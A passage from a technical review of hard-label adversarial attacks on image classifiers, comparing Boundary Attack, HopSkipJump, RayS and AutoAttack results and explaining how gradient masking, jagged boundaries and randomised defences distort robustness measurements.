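They described the perturbations for the two kinds of network as "fairly similar" in size and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. On MNIST the distance rises by only 8%. On CIFAR-10 the reported figure rises by a factor of 2.3, and the distance by the square root of that, about 1.5, which is hardly similar when measuring robustness. However, both CIFAR-10 perturbations are tiny. The typical change to a colour value goes from 0.6 to 0.9 of one brightness step, so the distilled network is still very easy to fool.

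The invariance argument implies only that the Boundary Attack would do equally well on the distilled network whether its temperature was 1 or 100. It does not predict equal distances for the standard and distilled networks, because distillation trains a new network that labels some images differently.

The boundary of the distilled CIFAR-10 network may really be farther away. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which uses a loss that does not saturate, also needed larger changes after distillation. For the easiest target class, its average L2 distance rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST. These distances are also upper bounds, averaged over separately trained networks, but the agreement between two very different attacks suggests a real increase.

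The 8% difference on MNIST is too small to interpret. On the standard MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack found a median squared distance of 0.0022 and the Boundary Attack found 0.0036, so the Boundary Attack's distance was 28% longer. That error is more than three times the difference it measured between the standard and distilled networks. Brendel and colleagues did not report an adapted white-box attack on the distilled networks, so their table does not give the size of the error there.

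The experiment does show that the Boundary Attack finds very small adversarial perturbations on networks where an unmodified gradient-based attack finds none. A gradient-based attack could also find them once Carlini and Wagner had diagnosed the masking, but the Boundary Attack worked without that diagnosis.

### HopSkipJump on four MNIST defences

Chen and colleagues claimed more broadly that "masked gradients, stochastic gradients, and non-differentiability are not barriers" to HopSkipJump. They based this on tests of four kinds of defended model, all for MNIST.

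On a distilled network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000, at an L∞ limit of 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries it matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and distillation had little effect on the number of queries it needed.

But an L∞ limit of 0.3 is generous for a network like this. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average distance of only 0.14 on a distilled MNIST network when targeting the easiest class. On an undefended MNIST network, HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.235 after 1,000 queries and 0.136 after 20,000. The 1,000-query estimate was therefore more than 70% too high, yet most images already counted as successes at 0.3. So although a 99% success rate at this limit is strong evidence that the defence fails, it does little to show that the attack measures distances accurately.

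The same limit is much harder to meet when attacking an adversarially trained network. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images, leaving the network with 87.58% accuracy. The basic iterative method, a gradient-based attack nearly identical to projected gradient descent, succeeded on 7.4%. On an MNIST network trained by the same method, Croce and Hein's best gradient-based attack left 89.75% accuracy and a score-based attack left 88.56%, so HopSkipJump's result was comparable to those of strong attacks. But adversarial training is not designed to mask gradients, so the result provides little evidence about defences that are.

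The evidence for stochastic gradients comes from a single defence, which takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the image. Chen and colleagues had to loosen HopSkipJump's binary search to keep the attack stable against this defence. Chen and Gu later tried RayS on a wider range of defences.

The most revealing test used a model with no gradients. Chen and colleagues set every pixel above a threshold to 1 and every other pixel to 0, then classified the result with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The output changes only when a pixel crosses the threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, slightly brightening a dark pixel is enough to change it to 1, and after 1,000 queries about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 of the original images.

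Thresholding pixels at 0.5 made the model harder to attack. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so an attacker must change one of these by at least 0.4 to move it across the threshold. Flipping m of them requires an L2 distance of at least 0.4√m, so a distance of 3 allows at most 56 flips. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and after 25,000 it succeeded within that distance on 99% of images.

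The invariance argument does not apply to this model, because the thresholding and the forest create a boundary unlike that of any ordinary network. HopSkipJump's theory does not apply either, since it assumes a smooth function S. The attack still worked, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim about non-differentiable models.

The Boundary Attack did much worse on the same forest. Its median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries, at least two-thirds too high. On the undefended MNIST network, the two attacks nearly agreed after 20,000 queries, with medians of 1.50 for the Boundary Attack and 1.48 for HopSkipJump. Neither attack uses gradients, but an evaluator using only the Boundary Attack would have considerably overestimated the forest's robustness.

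## Have hard-label attacks exposed false robustness that gradient attacks missed?

The random forest that HopSkipJump attacked has no gradients, so nobody could have relied on a gradient-based attack to measure its robustness. Gradient masking is more dangerous when gradient-based attacks run normally but wrongly indicate high robustness. Hard-label attacks have exposed such errors on several CIFAR-10 and MNIST models, although the causes differ.

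### RayS on three CIFAR-10 defences

In 2020, Chen and Gu ran RayS on three new defences, all variants of adversarial training, that were reported to have record robust accuracy. Sensible Adversarial Training stops building each training perturbation once it changes the label. Feature Scattering builds its perturbations without using the labels, and Adversarial Interpolation changes the training labels as well as the images.

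Chen and Gu picked 1,000 test images at random, set an L∞ limit of 0.031 and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack. The margin loss in the second column is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

| Attack | What it uses | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | gradients of cross-entropy | 60.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
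| SignHunter | scores, cross-entropy | 61.9% | 67.3% | 73.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | gradients of margin loss | 57.9% | 54.8% | 68.9% |
| Square Attack | scores, margin loss | 58.2% | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 66.6% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| RayS | labels | 42.5% | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The defended models were 18 to 28 points less accurate under RayS than under projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. That comparison slightly overstates RayS's advantage, because the defences' designers had published lower accuracies (57.2%, 60.6% and 68.7%) than Chen and Gu measured with projected gradient descent. Accuracy under RayS was 15, 16 and 22 points below those published figures, which is still a large correction.

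Chen and Gu blame the loss functions. Most attacks maximise a surrogate rather than working with the label directly. The surrogate is a smoother quantity that should rise as the image gets closer to being misclassified. Cross-entropy can be a poor surrogate because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.50 on two altered images. On the first, the other nine classes get about 0.056 each. On the second, a single wrong class gets 0.49. The loss is 0.69 for both images, but only the second is close to being misclassified.

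The margin loss does separate these two images, with values of about −2.2 and −0.02. Chen and Gu argue that it has similar flaws, since an image with a better margin is not necessarily easier to turn into an adversarial example. RayS instead compares distances to the boundary, and the closer of two boundary points is always better.

The table supports part of this explanation. SignHunter, a score-based attack on cross-entropy, came within about three points of projected gradient descent on the same loss. The two attacks on the margin loss were within half a point of each other. If corrupted gradients had been the main problem, the score-based attacks should have done much better than the gradient-based ones.

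However, using distance as the criterion was not enough by itself, since HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT also look for the nearest boundary and mostly missed the false robustness. HopSkipJump's 70.5% on Adversarial Interpolation is lower than the 75.3% from projected gradient descent but higher than the published 68.7%, so it would not have refuted the designers' claim.

### What better gradient-based attacks found

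Croce and Hein tested the same three defences with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The others are FAB, a gradient-based attack that minimises perturbation size, and the score-based Square Attack.

Their results show how much the loss mattered. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 56.64% accuracy on Sensible Adversarial Training, 64.42% on Feature Scattering and 71.40% on Adversarial Interpolation. With a loss based on the differences between logits, it left 48.41%, 48.96% and 49.40%. It did better still when it aimed at one wrong class at a time, trying the nine wrong classes in turn. For a target class t and correct class y, this version maximises

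(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The numerator turns positive when the target class overtakes the correct one, and the denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits. This attack left 35.93%, 37.29% and 37.54%.

Targeting individual classes removed about 12 points on each of the three defences, the largest drops among all the models on which Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the attack. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and on these models it probably often got stuck even though the boundary of another class was within reach.

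Gradient-based attacks could find the adversarial examples that RayS found, and many that it missed. Even the untargeted version of FAB, with five restarts, left accuracy at only 38.88%, 40.84% and 40.36%, lower than RayS did on every defence. The failure that RayS exposed was therefore limited to the usual gradient-based attacks.

### How far off was RayS?

The next table compares RayS with the full AutoAttack. Where it lists two accuracies without an attack, the first is from Chen and Gu and the second is from Croce and Hein.

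| Defence | Accuracy without attack | RayS | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 91.9% / 91.51% | 42.5% | 34.22% | 8.3 points |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% / 89.98% | 44.5% | 36.64% | 7.9 points |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% / 90.25% | 46.9% | 36.45% | 10.5 points |

RayS attacked 1,000 images, while AutoAttack attacked all 10,000 in the test set. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so sampling could explain part of each difference but not all of it.

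AutoAttack also had a slightly larger perturbation limit, 8/255 (about 0.0314), compared with 0.031 for RayS. Accuracy on these models falls by roughly 55 points between no perturbation and 8/255, so at that average rate the extra 0.0004 would lower accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

The model files are probably the same. Chen and Gu chose defences with open-source code, and *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's (2020) guide to their code, lists all three models as publicly available. The accuracies without an attack differ by at most 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

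Chen and Gu later published a leaderboard of RayS results that they describe as covering the full test set. It gives 43.9% for Sensible Adversarial Training, which widens the difference from AutoAttack to 9.7 points. The figures for the other two defences and the two other models in the original test are unchanged to the first decimal place. Four such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so Chen and Gu may have carried the old results over.

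AutoAttack's accuracies are also upper bounds. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, still listed them as the best known for the three defences, which ranked 88th, 89th and 91st of 99 entries. But for another defence on the list, k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack's 18.50% fell to 7.40% when evaluators restarted two of its attacks, mainly Square Attack. If a stronger attack lowers the three defences' accuracies too, RayS's error is larger than the table shows.

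### Detecting a false claim is easier than measuring robustness

RayS easily refuted the 68.7% robust accuracy claimed for Adversarial Interpolation by finding valid adversarial examples for clearly more images than that figure allows. Each of these examples counts against the claim, regardless of how many others RayS missed. But the 46.9% robust accuracy that RayS measured would be correct only if it had missed almost no adversarial examples, and it missed them for roughly one image in ten.

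Ranking models is harder than refuting a robustness claim, because the attack may overestimate one model's robustness more than another's. Chen and Gu concluded that the three defences were no better than standard adversarial training, which kept 54.0% accuracy under RayS. The RayS results alone could not prove this, since the true robust accuracy of standard adversarial training might have been well below 54.0%. AutoAttack results support their conclusion, with 44.04% accuracy for the best-known adversarially trained model and less than 37% for each of the three defences.

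Chen and Gu's leaderboard also shows that RayS detects an overstatement of robustness only when it is large. RayS brought accuracy below the published figure for only four of the 16 models: the three defences above and MART, another variant of adversarial training. MART's published accuracy was 65.0%, but its accuracy was 62.2% under RayS and 56.29% under AutoAttack. RayS therefore revealed less than 3 points of an overstatement of nearly 9.

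RayS did not expose the overstated robustness of MMA, a method that tries to enlarge the distance to the decision boundary during training. The model's accuracy under RayS was 47.7%, slightly above the published 47.2%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 41.44%. RayS's estimate was about 6 points above AutoAttack's on both MART and MMA, so it could expose only claims that overstated robustness by more than that. Chen and Gu warn that RayS can give higher figures than white-box attacks on truly robust models, and they recommend AutoAttack for the best estimate.

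### MNIST models that seemed robust in other norms

The best-known adversarially trained MNIST model, by Madry and colleagues, learned to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Under gradient-based attacks, it also seemed to resist L2 perturbations, which it had not been trained to resist. In its designers' own tests, the median adversarial perturbation had an L2 size of more than 5.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked Madry et al.'s adversarially trained network with an L2 limit of 1.5. The gradient-based basic iterative method left 88% accuracy, and the median distance to the adversarial examples it found was 4.8. A version that estimated gradients from the model's scores also left 88%, and transfer attacks left 94%. The hard-label Boundary Attack left 37%, with a median distance of 1.4. An undefended network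 had a median of 1.1 when the best of all the attacks was taken for each image, so the defended network's apparent L2 robustness had almost disappeared.

The same model was even weaker when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. Schott and colleagues designed a hard-label method for this, the Pointwise Attack. It adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong. The attack needed to change a median of 4 pixels to fool Madry and colleagues' model and 9 to fool the undefended network.

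Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own models with the same network design and tested each on 1,000 images. They also used the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. For L1, they compared SLIDE, their own gradient-based attack, with the Pointwise Attack. The hard-label attack in the L∞ row is Boundary Attack++, an early version of HopSkipJump.

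| Trained to resist | Attacked in | Gradient-based attack | Hard-label attack | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L∞, limit 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.5% | 91.1% |
| L∞ | L2, limit 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L∞ | L1, limit 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| L2 | L2, limit 2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Under projected gradient descent in L2, the model trained only for L∞ looked slightly more robust than the one trained for L2. Under the Boundary Attack, the L2-trained model looked much more robust. The Boundary Attack was weaker than projected gradient descent on the L2-trained model, as expected of an attack with less information.

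Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the first layer of the L∞-trained model. Training had turned it into a set of threshold filters, including some of the form

max(0, α(x − 0.3)),

where x is the brightness of a pixel and α is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are black, with x = 0, so these filters output zero. An L∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot brighten a black pixel enough to switch them on. It therefore works in a region where the loss is flat but smooth, and projected gradient descent copes well there.

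An attack with an L2 limit of 2 can brighten up to 44 black pixels just past 0.3, or turn four of them completely white. Either change would switch on filters that strongly affect the output. But at x = 0 the filter's derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to brighten. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images, it rose in sharp steps, and the hard-label attacks had found adversarial examples in directions perpendicular to those projected gradient descent had searched.

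This is gradient masking in the strict sense, unlike the CIFAR-10 cases, where a better loss made the gradients useful. It also limits the finding that standard adversarial training does not mask gradients. That finding concerned the norm used in training, and the MNIST model shows no sign of masking in L∞ either.

Training on more norms did not remove the problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on whichever of an L∞, L1 or L2 attack was strongest for each image. With L2 perturbations limited to 2, its accuracy was 75.7% under projected gradient descent, 59.7% under the Boundary Attack and 56.0% under all the L2 attacks combined. The model had again learned threshold filters, which lowered its training loss partly by keeping the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports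 the same weakness to the Pointwise and Boundary Attacks in MNIST models trained this way.

In Schott and colleagues' experiments, a gradient attack also exposed false robustness that the Boundary Attack missed. They trained a network on MNIST images in which every pixel had been rounded to black or white. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the network kept 84% accuracy under the Boundary Attack but only 11% under the basic iterative method, which used a smooth substitute for the gradient of the rounding step. An evaluator who relied on the Boundary Attack would have correctly rejected the L2 robustness of Madry and colleagues' model but wrongly accepted that of this network.

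### Re-evaluation of recent defences

RobustBench offers little independent evidence on the newest defences, because as of April 2026 the latest entries on its main CIFAR-10 list were from 2024. It also covers only image classifiers, so it cannot be used to check the 2025 malware defence whose designers cited HopSkipJump results as evidence of robustness.

None of the best-known accuracies on that list comes from a hard-label attack. Evaluators who improved on AutoAttack used other methods. For MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that removes small variations inside a trained network, they replaced a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation, which lowered accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. For a 2021 defence based on differential equations, they added adversarial examples made on a related model, which lowered accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

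Researchers still regularly use AutoAttack to measure robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) used it at several L∞ limits on 1,024 images per model, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

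## Can gradient masking mislead an attack that uses no gradients?

Gradient masking can mislead a hard-label attack only by changing some of the labels. Many defences change labels because they mask gradients by altering the network or its input. These alterations can move, bend or break up the decision boundary, making it harder to search.

### Masking that changes only the scores

AAA, the defence that changes a model's scores but not its labels, shows how strong score-level masking can be. Score-based attacks usually track the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and keep any change to the image that lowers it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed AAA to reverse this signal. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses each one, so that a true margin m between 0 and 6 becomes about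 6 − m. An attacker who cuts the true margin from 5 to 1 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 5 and discards the change. The reported margin remains positive, so the label stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, the score-based Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. With AAA added, the same network's accuracy under the attack was 80.59%. AAA's designers acknowledge that it does not improve worst-case robustness or stop hard-label attacks, because it barely affects the decision boundary. The invariance argument therefore applies almost exactly to this kind of defence.

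Score-level masking can also be accidental. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a defence that passed its output y through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this equals y, but computing it makes the gradients unstable, and attacks broke the defence once this step was removed.

Gradient masking can also mislead methods that use gradients to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows this for CLEVER, which was meant to give a lower bound on that distance. Hard-label distance estimates do not have this weakness, but they depend on the shape of the decision boundary.

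### Nearby regions that a binary search skips

HopSkipJump and RayS locate the boundary by binary search, which is reliable only if the label changes once along the line. Suppose a line runs from the original image to a starting image at distance 10. The label is wrong between 2.0 and 2.1 and again beyond 6, and is the original one everywhere else. A binary search proceeds like this:

| Query | Distance tested | Label | Remaining range |
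|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | original | 5 to 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | wrong | 5 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | wrong | 5 to 6.25 |
| 4 | 5.625 | original | 5.625 to 6.25 |
| 5 | 5.9375 | original | 5.9375 to 6.25 |

After ten queries the range is about 0.01 wide, and further queries only locate the crossing at 6 more precisely. The resulting distance is three times the distance to the nearest crossing, at 2.0.

Starting from another point beyond 6 on the line doesn't help. The upper end of the search range always has a wrong label, so it stays beyond 6. Each midpoint is at least half as far out as the upper end, so the search never tests a distance below 3.

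If a defence created the thin region at 2.0, it made the model much less robust on this image, but the search would return 6 with or without the defence.

Thin strips where the model returns the original label also cause errors. Suppose the label is wrong everywhere beyond 2 except between 4.9 and 5.1. The first query, at 5, returns the original label, so the search settles at 5.1 instead of 2. This time a different starting point can help. From 9, the search tests 4.5 and 2.25, gets a wrong label both times, and closes in on 2.

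OPT's initial scan uses steps of 0.05, so it would reach the thin region in the first example after about 40 queries. But OPT scans only its starting direction, so if it later settles at a distance near 6, it does not test distances near 2.

Thin regions also break an assumption behind OPT's convergence results, which is that g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ, changes gradually. Cheng and colleagues allow g to have kinks, which require more updates, but not jumps. In the example, g is 2.0 along the line and jumps to about 6 once the direction turns enough to miss the thin region.

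Cheng and colleagues point out that g, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction, can be continuous even when the classifier isn't. Their attack, OPT, found imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries for gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradients because their outputs change only in steps.

### Probes that point the wrong way

The error bound for HopSkipJump's estimated direction weakens as the boundary bends more sharply over the length of a probe.

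Even ordinary networks have decision boundaries that bend. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when a network uses ReLU, the usual function for setting negative values inside it to zero, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a single neuron switches on or off. Probes estimate a single well-defined direction as long as they stay around one flat piece, but they mix the directions of two or more pieces when they cross a bend.

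A defence that adds many small folds to the boundary could therefore mislead the attack. For example, a boundary in two dimensions might be level overall but have teeth like a saw, with sides that slope at 80°. If the wrong label lies above it, the most useful direction is straight up. Probes much shorter than a tooth detect only one of its sides and give a direction 80° from vertical, with a cosine of 0.17. Probes much longer than a tooth average over many sides and give a direction that is nearly vertical.

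At an L2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump's probes are only about 0.0003 long, or 0.003 with the longer setting in Chen and colleagues' appendix. Jaggedness in the decision boundary that is far too small to matter for the distance could still spoil the attack's estimate of the gradient direction.

Bends in the boundary can also spoil the step an attack takes after estimating a direction. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that chooses each step by drawing a tangent to a small hemisphere on the boundary. The attack assumes the boundary is nearly flat, so a strong bend in one direction makes the step poor, though a bend the other way does no harm. Shrinking the hemisphere makes the boundary look flat again but shortens every step in proportion. The paper's solution is to stretch the hemisphere into half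 an ellipsoid.

But a curved boundary isn't always harder to attack. Liu and colleagues tracked their hard-label attack and a competing one on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their attack passed through regions of higher average curvature, and its perturbations shrank faster. The two attacks differ in other ways, so curvature may not be the reason, but the result is evidence against treating high curvature as a sign that a search is failing.

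### Isolated regions and traps

Some wrong-label regions are hard to find because no path of small steps leads to them. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples to a CIFAR-10 image form a ball of radius 0.1 whose centre is at distance 1 from the image. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ directions from the image hit this ball, so a random starting direction will almost certainly miss it. An attack that moves along the boundary of another region reaches the ball only if one of its steps lands there.

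An attack can also get stuck at a boundary point from which every small step looks worse. Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the label is wrong above height 2. A spike of the wrong-label region, 0.1 wide and 0.1 deep, extends down to (1, 1.9), and the Boundary Attack has reached its tip. The tip is 2.15 from the original image, while the closest point on the level part of the boundary is 2.0 away. But any step towards the original image, or any sideways step shorter than about 0.2, leaves the spike and returns the original label.

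The Boundary Attack shortens its steps after failures. This makes it even less likely to escape, and the shrinking steps look the same as convergence. RayS might do better, because flipping half the signs in its search direction changes that direction a lot.

In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) demonstrated this kind of trap on a two-dimensional model with a smooth, wavy boundary. They ran each of three attacks 100,000 times from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the nearest adversarial point, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. All three could find it from a different starting point.

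They found similar cases in targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. For some pairs of original and starting images, the adversarial image was still at an L2 distance of at least 0.9 from the original after 50,000 queries. In the hard case they plotted, continuing to 100,000 queries did not reduce this distance.

Neither of these models masks its gradients, so traps arise without masking. A defence that roughens the boundary could add more traps, but Vo and colleagues did not test that. The only gradient-masking defence they tested was defensive distillation, which mainly affects the scores. Against that defence, their own hard-label attack matched Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump and beat Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

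### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Their defence, k-WTA, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the strongest results kept the largest tenth of the values in each layer.

A tiny change to the input can swap the order of two values and make the output jump. Suppose a layer has the values 3.00 and 2.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −2 and adds the results. With k = 1, the first layer keeps only the first value, and the output is 6. If the values swap, it keeps only the second, and the output is −6. A ReLU network keeps both values, so the same swap moves the output only from 0.02 to −0.02.

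In a deep network, a swap in an early layer can change which values survive in every later layer. For fixed values of k, the network is still linear wherever the set of surviving values stays the same, but its output can jump where that set changes. Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a randomly initialised layer is, the smaller the input change that is enough to alter this set. They argued that the jumps would be so dense that gradients would become useless to an attacker. They also expected attacks based on smooth approximations to fail, because the approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer.

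A jump in the scores changes the label only if it is larger than the margin. Where a jump is that large, k-WTA changes the decision boundary as well as the gradients, so the invariance argument does not apply.

Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031, using several gradient-based attacks. Without adversarial training, the k-WTA network kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for a ReLU network. With adversarial training, their table gives 50.7% for k-WTA and 43.6% for ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.7% as 50.0%.)

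The only attacks Xiao and colleagues ran on k-WTA without access to the defended network's gradients were transfer attacks. These were weaker than the gradient-based attacks, which Xiao and colleagues took as a sign that k-WTA did not have the usual problem of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues objected that transfer attacks are often weak, because separately trained networks can differ greatly internally. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. They considered the lack of score-based and hard-label attacks the most serious gap in the evaluation.

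They first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest logit along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. Even over that tiny range, the gap repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. The gradient measures only the slope between jumps, but the jumps account for most of the change.

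Their successful attack smoothed out the jumps. At each step, they made 20,000 copies of the image, added different random noise to each with a standard deviation of 8/255 per value, and averaged the gradients of the cross-entropy loss across the copies. The attack ran for 100 steps, so it needed two million gradient calculations per image. It reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. The defence had therefore removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

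This attack computed gradients inside the network, which requires white-box access, so it was not a hard-label attack. Tramèr and colleagues first suggested a black-box attack that would query the model and estimate gradients over larger distances, but the attack they report averages true gradients. The team, which included Wieland Brendel, a co-author of the Boundary Attack paper, argues that hard-label attacks can perform as well as gradient-based ones if run until they converge. However, they report no hard-label result on k-WTA, and convergence alone isn't enough, because the search in the binary-search example has fully converged when it returns 6.

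The averaging attack also suggests why HopSkipJump might struggle with its standard settings. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 1.74. That is more than 5,000 times the length of HopSkipJump's probes at a distance of 1, or more than 500 times with the longer setting. If the boundary is as jagged as the plotted scores, such short probes would pick up individual jags. Longer probes might average them out, much as the noise did for the gradients.

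There are also reasons to expect a hard-label attack to succeed. If wrong-label regions are common around an image, even an undirected search will find some of them, as projected gradient descent apparently did. RobustBench's evaluators lowered the defence's measured accuracy mainly by restarting the Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients.

An attack in *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) comes closer to a hard-label test. It labels training images by querying the k-WTA network, trains a substitute network on those labels, and runs gradient-based attacks on the substitute. The resulting images fooled k-WTA about as often as they fooled an undefended network, or slightly more often. The attack used only labels from the defended network, so hiding that network's gradients gave no protection. But the attacker also had training images and did not search for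 the nearest point on the boundary. The paper left out attacks that do.

### Measurements on deterministic defences

Few studies have directly measured how deterministic masking misleads hard-label attacks, and this part of the case against them rests more on geometric arguments than on experiments. The clearest result comes from Schott and colleagues, who tested a network with MNIST pixels rounded to black or white. The Boundary Attack greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

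Rounding removes the gradient and also gives the boundary sharp corners. Suppose the nearest adversarial example needs nine black pixels to round to white. Each must rise from 0 to 0.5, so the L2 distance is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, the limit in that test. At this corner, all nine pixels are just above the threshold. A small random step lowers each one with a probability of about one half, and the original label returns if any falls below 0.5. Only about one step in 512 keeps the wrong label, compared with about half on a flat boundary. The Boundary Attack would respond to the failures by shortening its steps, but shorter steps fail just as often at a corner.

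This could explain much of the overestimate, although Schott and colleagues' figures do not separate the effect of the corners from that of an unfinished search. On the random forest with pixels thresholded at 0.5, HopSkipJump did much better than the Boundary Attack with access to the same labels, so at least part of the Boundary Attack's error there came from how it searches.

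## What goes wrong when the defended model answers at random?

The rounded network that misled the Boundary Attack always gave the same image the same label, but many defences add noise to the image, crop it at random or switch off random parts of the network, so two identical queries can return different labels. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues warned that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

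A randomised model returns each label with some probability for a given image, and its decision boundary is where the most likely label changes. Noise is most likely to change the model's answer near this boundary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value before classification. The noise changed the labels of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images 2.1% of the time. It changed the labels of images submitted by four hard-label attacks about 25% of the time, because these attacks make most of their queries near the boundary.

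### Wrong answers in a binary search

Suppose a binary search runs from the original image, at distance 0, to a misclassified image at distance 10, and the boundary is at 4. The first query, at 5, should return a wrong label. If the model randomly returns the original label instead, the search discards everything below 5. All later midpoints lie beyond the boundary, so the search converges to 5, which overestimates the distance to the boundary by 25%.

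Now suppose the boundary is at 6 and the query at 5 returns a wrong label by chance. The search discards everything above 5, gets the original label at all later midpoints, and again ends at 5. This time it returns an image that the model usually classifies correctly. A binary search never goes back to a range it has discarded, so it can't recover from either error.

The final steps of the binary search are the most likely to go wrong, because their midpoints lie closest to the boundary. If each of the last five answers is wrong with probability 0.3, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A late error moves the result only slightly, but that shift can be much larger than the distance from the result to HopSkipJump's probes. If the label changes sharply at the boundary, nearly all the probes then land on one side of it, and the few that get a different label get it by chance.

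### Noise in direction estimates

Noisy labels also weaken the direction estimate when the search has found the boundary exactly. HopSkipJump averages random vectors after giving each a sign, and a vector with the wrong sign cancels a useful one. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, work out the approximate cosine between the estimate and the true direction for n probes of an image with d values:

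cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)).

Here α measures how much an average probe reveals. At a sharp boundary where each label is wrong with probability ε, α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π), so keeping the same cosine takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes as it would without noise. That is 1.2 times as many if 5% of the labels are wrong, 6 times if 30% are, and 100 times if 45% are.

An attack can need far more queries when the probabilities change gradually across the boundary, as they do when a defence adds noise to the image. A short probe then barely changes the probability of a wrong label, and the model's answer is close to a coin toss. For short probes, α is proportional to their length, so an attack needs a hundred times as many probes if they are a tenth as long. HopSkipJump's probes are tiny compared with the noise. Byun and colleagues' noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.55,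 1,700 times the length of a HopSkipJump probe at distance 1.

### Repeating each query

One remedy is to submit each image several times and use the majority label. The table shows this method applied to the last five search steps, with each individual answer still wrong with probability 0.3.

| Queries per step | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that all five steps are right | Total queries |
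|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 5 |
| 3 | 22% | 30% | 15 |
| 9 | 10% | 59% | 45 |
| 25 | 2% | 92% | 125 |

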